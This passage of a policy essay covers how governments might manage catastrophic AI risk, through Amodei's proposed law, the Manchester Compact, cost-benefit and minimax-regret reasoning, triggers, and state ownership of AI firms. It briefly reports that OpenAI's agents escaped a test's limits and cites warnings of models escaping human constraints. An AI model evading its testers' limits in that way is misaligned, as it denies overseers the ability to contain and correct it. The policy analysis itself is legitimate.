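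Burnham also told Parliament that AI had apparently assisted a cyberattack that forced the work and pensions ministry's services offline in November. Investigators are still examining the attack. If they confirm his account, officials can draw on a real case when they next write a worst-case scenario for a cyberattack.

### What Amodei has proposed

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has made the most detailed recent proposals from industry. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law for developers of the most advanced AI. The law would require them to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. The government could block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a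 general pause, arguing that it is infeasible and would let authoritarian states get ahead.

The waiting period would matter most if AI greatly accelerated research. If a company needed six months to develop each much stronger model, a 90-day wait would extend that to nine months. If AI cut the development time to one month, the same wait would extend it to four, so the company would produce three such models a year instead of 12. However fast the research became, a 90-day wait would allow only about four a year. The rule would have to define "much stronger", and companies would have an incentive to release many models that each fell just short of the definition.

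The effectiveness of the available legal and policy measures against catastrophic harms from AI remains uncertain, so Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts for RAND in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*.

Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). A common accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had warned that a reversal in AI investment could cause a recession, made this accusation against the November plan. He had earlier told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that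 he also suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which set off the latest calls for reform, was "orchestrated".

Others make the accusation but want more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks regulation is necessary and that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

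Rules can favour large firms. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $40 million would spend half its revenue on them, while Anthropic, with revenue of $17 billion in a quarter, would take in that amount in under three hours. Congress could avoid this by applying the law only to the most capable models, which small firms can't afford to train.

The waiting period is harder to judge, because it would let competitors catch up if it applied only to the leader but could let Anthropic keep its lead if it applied to everyone. A legislator who suspects regulatory capture can check who is exempt and who appoints the evaluators, and change those provisions without rejecting the rest.

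### Britain's compact and China's warnings

Burnham wants to reach an international agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

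The principles are so broad that most governments could sign them without changing anything. Whether the compact has any effect will depend on details such as how soon a company must report an incident and what happens if it doesn't. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards for discussion. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027. If the recent trend in METR's measurements continues, by then AI will be able to complete tasks about ten times longer than it can now. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long.

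Chinese officials have also begun to warn of catastrophe. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life. The essay makes it harder to argue that China would never discuss limits, though it is not law. Amodei also credits the White House with taking steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

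Much of this activity is still only a plan.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register | In use; treats AI as a chronic risk |
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | In force; requires assessment and planning, not limits on AI |
| AI Security Institute's tests | Under way, with companies' consent |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Begun voluntarily |
| UK AI Cabinet committee | Announced in November |
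| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law |
| Amodei's law for advanced AI | Proposed |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed |
| Canadian workshop's recommendations | Authors' advice |
| Chinese AI legislation and safety standards | Promised |

Nothing on this list that is already in force would stop a company from training a dangerous model.

### Whether talk of catastrophe is itself hype

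Some critics think that warnings of catastrophe are a form of advertising, because a product that might end the world also sounds powerful enough to transform a business. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that talk of existential risk helps keep money flowing into AGI, because investors can present an extreme gamble as an ethical duty. Such talk also makes a few companies look like the rightful guardians of humanity's future, although nobody elected them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

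The criticism has some merit. Anthropic profits if customers believe its models are extraordinarily capable, and a minister who hears about risk only from AI companies may see them as the only people qualified to manage it. Attention to extinction can also distract from less dramatic problems, as fears of grey goo might have distracted from the risks of nanoparticles.

A speaker's motive does not settle whether a claim is true. If Anthropic would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, its warnings would be evidence of neither danger nor safety, and they should not change a minister's estimate of the risk. The same applies to reassurance from people who want investment to continue.

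Some facts also fit poorly with the theory that warnings of catastrophe are marketing. Companies with dangerous products have more often hidden the danger, as tobacco firms did. Belsunces Gonçalves describes a movement that treats regulation as obsolete, whereas Amodei is asking for a law that would let the government block Anthropic's own training. Critics could answer that the law would protect Anthropic from competitors, and they may be right, but the theory is very hard to test if both opposition to regulation and support for it count as evidence of self-interest.

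People who do not sell AI have given similar warnings. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has spoken of "potential future risks" from autonomous systems that evade human control, according to the House of Lords Library. The AI Security Institute and *Qiushi* have no part in Anthropic's marketing, but they may have taken some of their ideas from the companies, and Beijing would benefit if American companies slowed down. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached its view independently.

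Governments have to examine the claim itself, as the academies did with grey goo. For AI, there is evidence for some of the early steps towards a catastrophe, since OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026. The evidence that an escaped system could do irreversible harm on a global scale is much weaker. Better tests could improve it, but they require access to the most capable models, which the companies control. Ministers therefore have reason to want independent evaluators inside Anthropic, whether they think the company exaggerates the danger or understates it.

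## How governments can choose measures without agreeing on a forecast

In 1908 a government could have changed the design of cars quite easily, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution they would cause. By the time the pollution was obvious, whole cities depended on cars. Scholars call this problem the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but at that stage nobody knows enough about its effects to justify controlling it. Once the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow", a line Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. A ministry can look for measures that people with different forecasts would all choose, since ordering a better forecast will not get it out of the dilemma.

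Governments have controlled some dangerous technologies in time, so the dilemma isn't literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares risks that governments have managed well and badly. Regulators acted only after millions of dirty cars were on the roads, but they eventually wrote adequate rules because scientists already understood the pollutants. Tighter controls also cut estimated deaths from American coal power from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. Reactors and airliners fail in less predictable ways, but skilled organisations run them and engineers build in several layers of protection, so one fault seldom becomes a disaster.

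The article counts technologies with broad, loosely defined abilities among the hardest to manage, and AI is one of them. But AI shares one helpful feature with reactors, because only a few companies can train the most capable models. Governments can deal with those companies much more easily than with hundreds of millions of users. Catching up late, as regulators did with cars, works only if people can repair the damage.

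### When a measure is worth its cost

The simplest test compares the cost of a measure with the loss it should prevent. A measure pays on average if

probability of the harm > cost of the measure ÷ loss the measure would avert

Suppose a cyberattack could cost a country £100 billion, and £200 million of backup equipment would cut that loss by 10 per cent, or £10 billion. Since £200 million is 2 per cent of £10 billion, buying the equipment makes sense if the chance of an attack is above 2 per cent. An official who puts the chance at 5 per cent and another who puts it at 40 should both approve the purchase.

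The break-even point moves a long way when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Loss averted | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | £10 billion | 2% |
| The equipment costs £400 million | £10 billion | 4% |
| It cuts the loss by only 5 per cent | £5 billion | 4% |
| The attack would cost only £50 billion | £5 billion | 4% |
| All three of these changes | £2.5 billion | 16% |
| Half the cost, twice the loss and twice the cut | £40 billion | 0.25% |

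If each input is wrong by a factor of two, the answer could therefore be anywhere from 0.25 to 16 per cent. An official who thinks the chance of an attack is 5 per cent should check the inputs before approving anything, while one who thinks it is 40 per cent has less need to.

The probability and the cost must also cover the same period. If £200 million buys equipment that lasts ten years, the purchase breaks even at a chance of about 0.2 per cent a year. If the country has to spend that much every year, the annual chance has to be 2 per cent. An advocate who treats yearly spending as a one-off purchase can make the break-even chance look ten times lower than it is.

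Even a measure that passes may be a poor use of money. If flood defences would save £3 for every £1 spent, the backup equipment has to save £600 million on average to match that return, which raises the required probability to 6 per cent.

The method becomes unreliable when the loss is enormous and the probability is a guess. Suppose someone values a global catastrophe at £1,000 trillion. A £200 million measure that cut the loss by 10 per cent would break even if the catastrophe had a one in 500,000 chance of happening. No test or historical record could distinguish that risk from one in 50 million, so the result depends on which number the advocate picks. Opposite proposals could both pass, since a ban on advanced AI might have a tiny chance of preventing extinction and a subsidy for it might have a tiny chance of producing the drug that stops a deadly pandemic.

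Catastrophes still deserve attention, since good evidence for a 1 per cent chance of one makes a very strong case for acting. But a minister who hears a tiny probability should ask what evidence supports it, and whether the same evidence would fit a figure a hundred times smaller.

### Choosing the smallest regret

If officials cannot agree even roughly on probabilities, they can compare policies by regret. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse the country does under it than under the best policy for that future. Under the minimax regret rule, they choose the policy whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest.

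The figures in the table below are invented. Each cell shows the total cost to the country in billions of pounds, including damage and lost growth, followed by the regret in brackets. Preparing means buying backup systems, testing models and training staff, while restricting means setting strict limits on what companies may develop.

| Policy | Slow progress | Steady change | Rapid and dangerous change | Largest regret |
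|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 10 (6) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Prepare | 2 (2) | 4 (0) | 50 (20) | 20 |
| Restrict | 10 (10) | 30 (26) | 30 (0) | 26 |

If change is steady, for example, preparing is the best policy and costs £4 billion. Waiting costs £10 billion, so its regret is the £6 billion difference. Preparing has the smallest maximum regret, so the rule selects it. A minister who cared only about avoiding the worst outcome would restrict AI instead, because restriction never costs more than £30 billion.

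Preparing also has the lowest expected cost, as long as slow progress and steady change are equally likely and the chance of rapid and dangerous change is below about 46 per cent. An optimist who puts that chance at 5 per cent and a pessimist who puts it at 40 would both choose to prepare.

A small change in the estimates would change the result. If preparation worked a little worse and left the country with £60 billion of costs in the dangerous future, preparation's largest regret would be £30 billion, and the rule would favour restriction.

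Adding a policy that the rule rejects can also change which of the other policies it recommends. Suppose someone adds a total ban to the table, costing £40 billion, £60 billion and £10 billion in the three futures. The rule rejects the ban because its largest regret is £56 billion. But the ban reduces the lowest cost in the dangerous future to £10 billion, which raises the largest regret of preparing to £40 billion. The largest regret of restriction is still £26 billion, so the rule now recommends restriction. A lobby group could therefore change the recommendation by adding an extreme option that it never expected anyone to adopt. Officials can guard against this by agreeing on the list of policies before anyone fills in the figures, and by looking at the costs as well as the regrets.

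### Paying to decide later

Collingridge's remedies were mostly ways to make mistakes easier to correct. According to Genus and Stirling, they included keeping several technologies available, choosing ones that tolerate errors, and managing how entrenched any one of them becomes. A system of many small units also leaves more choices open than a system of a few very large units.

Option value is economists' term for the benefit of being able to decide later. Suppose a government expects new data centres to need 1,000 megawatts of electricity. It could build one large power station for £1 billion, or four small ones with the same total capacity for £300 million each, £1.2 billion in all. If there is an even chance that the data centres will need only a quarter of that power, building one small station first and adding the other three only if demand appears would cost £750 million on average.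 The large station would be cheaper on average only if the chance of full demand were above about 78 per cent. This assumes that the government can build the extra stations in time.

Option value is often a reason to wait, but it can also be a reason to act early. Once a developer has published the weights of a dangerous model, no government can make everyone delete their copies. A temporary rule against publication would leave open the choice between publishing the weights and withholding them.

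A low-regret measure costs little if the feared future never arrives and helps a good deal if it does. One example is replacing the old computer systems that pay unemployment benefits, since new ones would also be useful in an ordinary recession. Officials should be wary of the label, though, because it is easy to apply and the costs add up. Fifty "low-regret" programmes at £200 million each would cost £10 billion. Such measures may also be far too weak, since a country that prepares still loses £50 billion in the invented dangerous future.

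### Triggers

A government can also agree now on what it will do later by setting triggers. A trigger is a measurable event, agreed in advance, that sets off a prepared policy action. It needs an indicator, a threshold, a body responsible for checking the indicator, and an action that is ready to start.

| Indicator | Threshold | Responsible body | Prepared action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment among office workers | Rises by 2 percentage points in a year | National statistics office | Unemployment benefits last longer |
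| Research papers written by AI agents | Expert reviewers accept half of them | Public testing institute | Inspectors start work inside AI companies |
| Hospitals that rely on one AI supplier | More than 40 per cent | Health ministry | New contracts go to other suppliers |

Triggers make agreement easier because sceptics expect the threshold never to be reached, so they give up little by accepting it. Triggers also don't require anyone to predict when a change will happen. *NNCTA's National Objectives, Technology Criticality, and Technology Assessment*, from an American pilot project on assessing important technologies, explains that the direction of technical change is far easier to predict than its timing. Solar power, for instance, cost less in 2019 than experts had expected it to cost in 2030.

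In the 1976 swine flu programme, officials could have stored the vaccine, as one adviser suggested, and agreed to start immunising people once doctors confirmed that the virus was spreading outside Fort Dix. The drawback was the time distribution would have taken.

Delay is an even bigger problem with AI. Suppose ministers decide that AI agents become dangerous when they can complete 100-hour tasks, and that the length of task agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, which is METR's latest estimate. If testers take three months to publish a result and the government takes six months to act, that length will have grown almost sixfold by the time the government has acted. To act in time, ministers would have to set the threshold at about 18 hours, which the best public models have already passed.

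Uncertain measurements can also leave officials unsure whether a trigger has been met. METR's estimate for one model in early 2026 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true figure could have been on either side of an 18-hour threshold. The rules should specify whether officials act on the central estimate or wait for a second test. Waiting makes sense before imposing an expensive restriction, but much less sense before sending an inspector.

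Data quality also depends on who collects the data. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) recommends checking whether data are current and complete, and whether the source has a stake in how people interpret them. A company that measures its own model's dangerous abilities has such a stake, even if its staff are honest.

Political pressure can stop a trigger from working even when the data are good. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes an argument from fisheries research. Nobody knows exactly how large a catch is safe, so the industry presses officials to choose an optimistic estimate, and boats catch too many fish despite the legal limit. An AI company facing an inspection would have the same reason to argue for the most reassuring interpretation of a test result.

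A later government could also raise the threshold or stop paying the body that checks it. NNCTA warns that it may take 10 to 30 years or more to find out whether a technology policy has worked, much longer than most governments last. Legislators can make a trigger harder to abandon by passing the law and setting aside the money in advance, so that the action starts unless they vote openly to stop it. They still need the power to stop it because a banking crisis might raise unemployment among office workers, and then longer benefits would still help but new limits on AI would not.

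### Three priorities for AI policy

People who accept all these methods still disagree about what governments should do first. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that institutional reform and resilience should come first. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but society to change only about as fast as people and organisations adapt. They consider resilience, the ability to withstand damage and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

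They criticise two other groups. The first expects superintelligence to overcome every practical obstacle. They place many AI chief executives in it, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI's progress. The second treats existing professions and rules as fixed and tries to protect them from AI.

In medicine, an enthusiast might predict that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic might reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right but should go on to find out whether testing could safely be made faster. A health ministry can investigate that without knowing how many new drugs AI will produce.

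Kapoor and colleagues' argument is weaker for sudden harm. A hospital has to reorganise its work before it benefits from AI, but a criminal can use AI to attack the hospital before it has reorganised. Relying on resilience also means assuming that recovery is possible. It is unfair to suggest that everyone who wants to slow AI down believes in all-powerful machines, since someone could want more time because institutions adapt slowly. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a slower pace can provide valuable time. They were also announcing a new research organisation, STABL, so they had an incentive to present their position as one that others had neglected.

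Another group wants governments to have the power to slow or block development, which Amodei's proposed law would give them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal". The reply argues that superintelligent AI could bring changes so great that better governance is urgent. If the harm might be irreversible, governments have to act during the early stage that Collingridge described, while a few companies still control the technology, even though no one will yet know how large the danger is.

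A third group worries more about losing growth. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told other G7 leaders that the biggest risk from AI was China getting ahead of America, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. He also praised technology companies for investing $750 billion in AI in 2026 and asked whether they could do more.

The cost of lost growth belongs in the same calculation as the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose a restriction lowers growth by 0.1 percentage points a year in a £3 trillion economy. After ten years the economy is about 1 per cent smaller, which costs £30 billion a year. If the restriction prevented 10 per cent of a £100 billion loss, it would save only £10 billion and would not be worthwhile even if that loss were certain every year. If it halved the loss from a £1 trillion catastrophe, it would break even at a probability of 6 per cent a year. Much of the disagreement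 between the second and third groups is therefore about how large the worst losses are and whether restrictions would prevent them.

Some evidence could narrow the disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues run tests in which AI agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers have so far firmly rejected the agents' papers. If reviewers began to accept them, self-improving AI would look closer, which would strengthen the case for tighter controls. Several more years of rejections would support those who expect gradual change.

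Ministers don't have to wait for that, because several measures serve more than one of these aims. The table is a rough judgement.

| Measure | Reform and resilience | Slowing or blocking AI | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual backups for power, water and hospitals | Helps | Helps if AI has to be switched off | Helps, since outages are expensive |
| Public testing of advanced models | Helps | Essential | Small cost if testing is quick |
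| Faster clinical trials | Helps | Little effect | Helps |
| Rules protecting professions from AI | Harms reform | Slows use more than development | Harms |
| Power to halt training | Could buy time | Essential | Could be very costly |
| Subsidies for more powerful models | Little help | Harms | May help |

Backups for essential services are probably the easiest place to start. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure is coming to rely on AI faster than people can protect it against the risks. A water company that can still run its pumps by hand is better off whether it faces a cyberattack, the bankruptcy of its AI supplier or an ordinary software fault.

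The popularity of resilience is also a reason for some caution. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500 per cent in a year, and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". AI companies may like the idea partly because it requires more change from hospitals and water companies than from AI companies themselves. A ministry should therefore specify which service must recover, from what and how quickly, and who pays.

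No design for a power to halt training will satisfy everyone. Governments could limit the harm to growth by applying the power only to the most capable models and requiring evidence from a test before using it, but people who fear any such power would still object. Ministers therefore have to decide openly whether to have it.

### When the government has a stake in AI

All these methods assume that the government wants an honest answer, but it may also be promoting AI to voters, buying it for public services and investing in the companies it regulates.

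Promotion can distort analysis before any money is spent. When US Treasury analysts drafted a warning about an AI crash, the department's spokesperson responded by repeating that AI would bring a golden age. NNCTA found that past official lists of critical technologies often did little more than reflect stakeholders' interests. In *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, Koopman (2026) reported a warning that Britain would depend on other people's technology unless ministers urgently invested in domestic firms. That may be good economic advice, but the department that would promote those firms also runs the AI Security Institute.

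The conflict is sharper when the government owns shares. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US government already has stakes in Intel and IBM, although no legal mechanism exists for giving the public shares in AI companies. *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 per cent. That stake would be worth $42.5 billion at a valuation of $850 billion. If a safety ruling then cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, the government would lose $8.5 billion, or $85 billion if it held the 50 per cent stake that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

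Governments already gain from companies' profits through tax, so they all have this conflict. Shares in a single company are worse because they also give the government a reason to favour that company over its competitors. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* points out that giving away a little equity might cost a company less than harsh regulation or a break-up. The investment might also do badly. In a poll of finance experts reported in the Clark Center's *Government as Owner*, 67 per cent, weighted by confidence, agreed that American government stakes measurably harm companies' performance.

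A government can have a financial interest in a company's sales without owning any of its shares. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* describes how the United States lets Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in exchange for part of the revenue. The government therefore earns money by approving sales that its own officials must review for risks to national security.

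Buying AI can make it harder for a government to regulate the company that supplies it. If tax offices and hospitals all depend on one company's models, a regulator that orders the company to switch off those models will also shut down public services. A government that is a large customer can insist on safety tests before it signs a contract, but it keeps that power only if it can change suppliers.

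The usual safeguard is to separate regulation from promotion and ownership. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulation to a new body. OECD guidelines recommend separating ownership from regulation, and the US government's approach to taking stakes in companies does not meet that standard, according to SoftwareSeni's *Beyond Intel When the US Government Becomes a Routine Shareholder*.

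For AI, a separate fund could hold the government's shares without voting rights, and an independent regulator could have its own budget and a head whom ministers could not easily dismiss. If the fund held shares in every large AI company, the government would have less reason to favour any one of them, though it would still profit from weak regulation of the whole industry. The regulator should therefore publish its test results and its advice to ministers, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Ministers could still overrule the advice, but they would have to explain why, and voters could see how much the government's shares were worth at the time.
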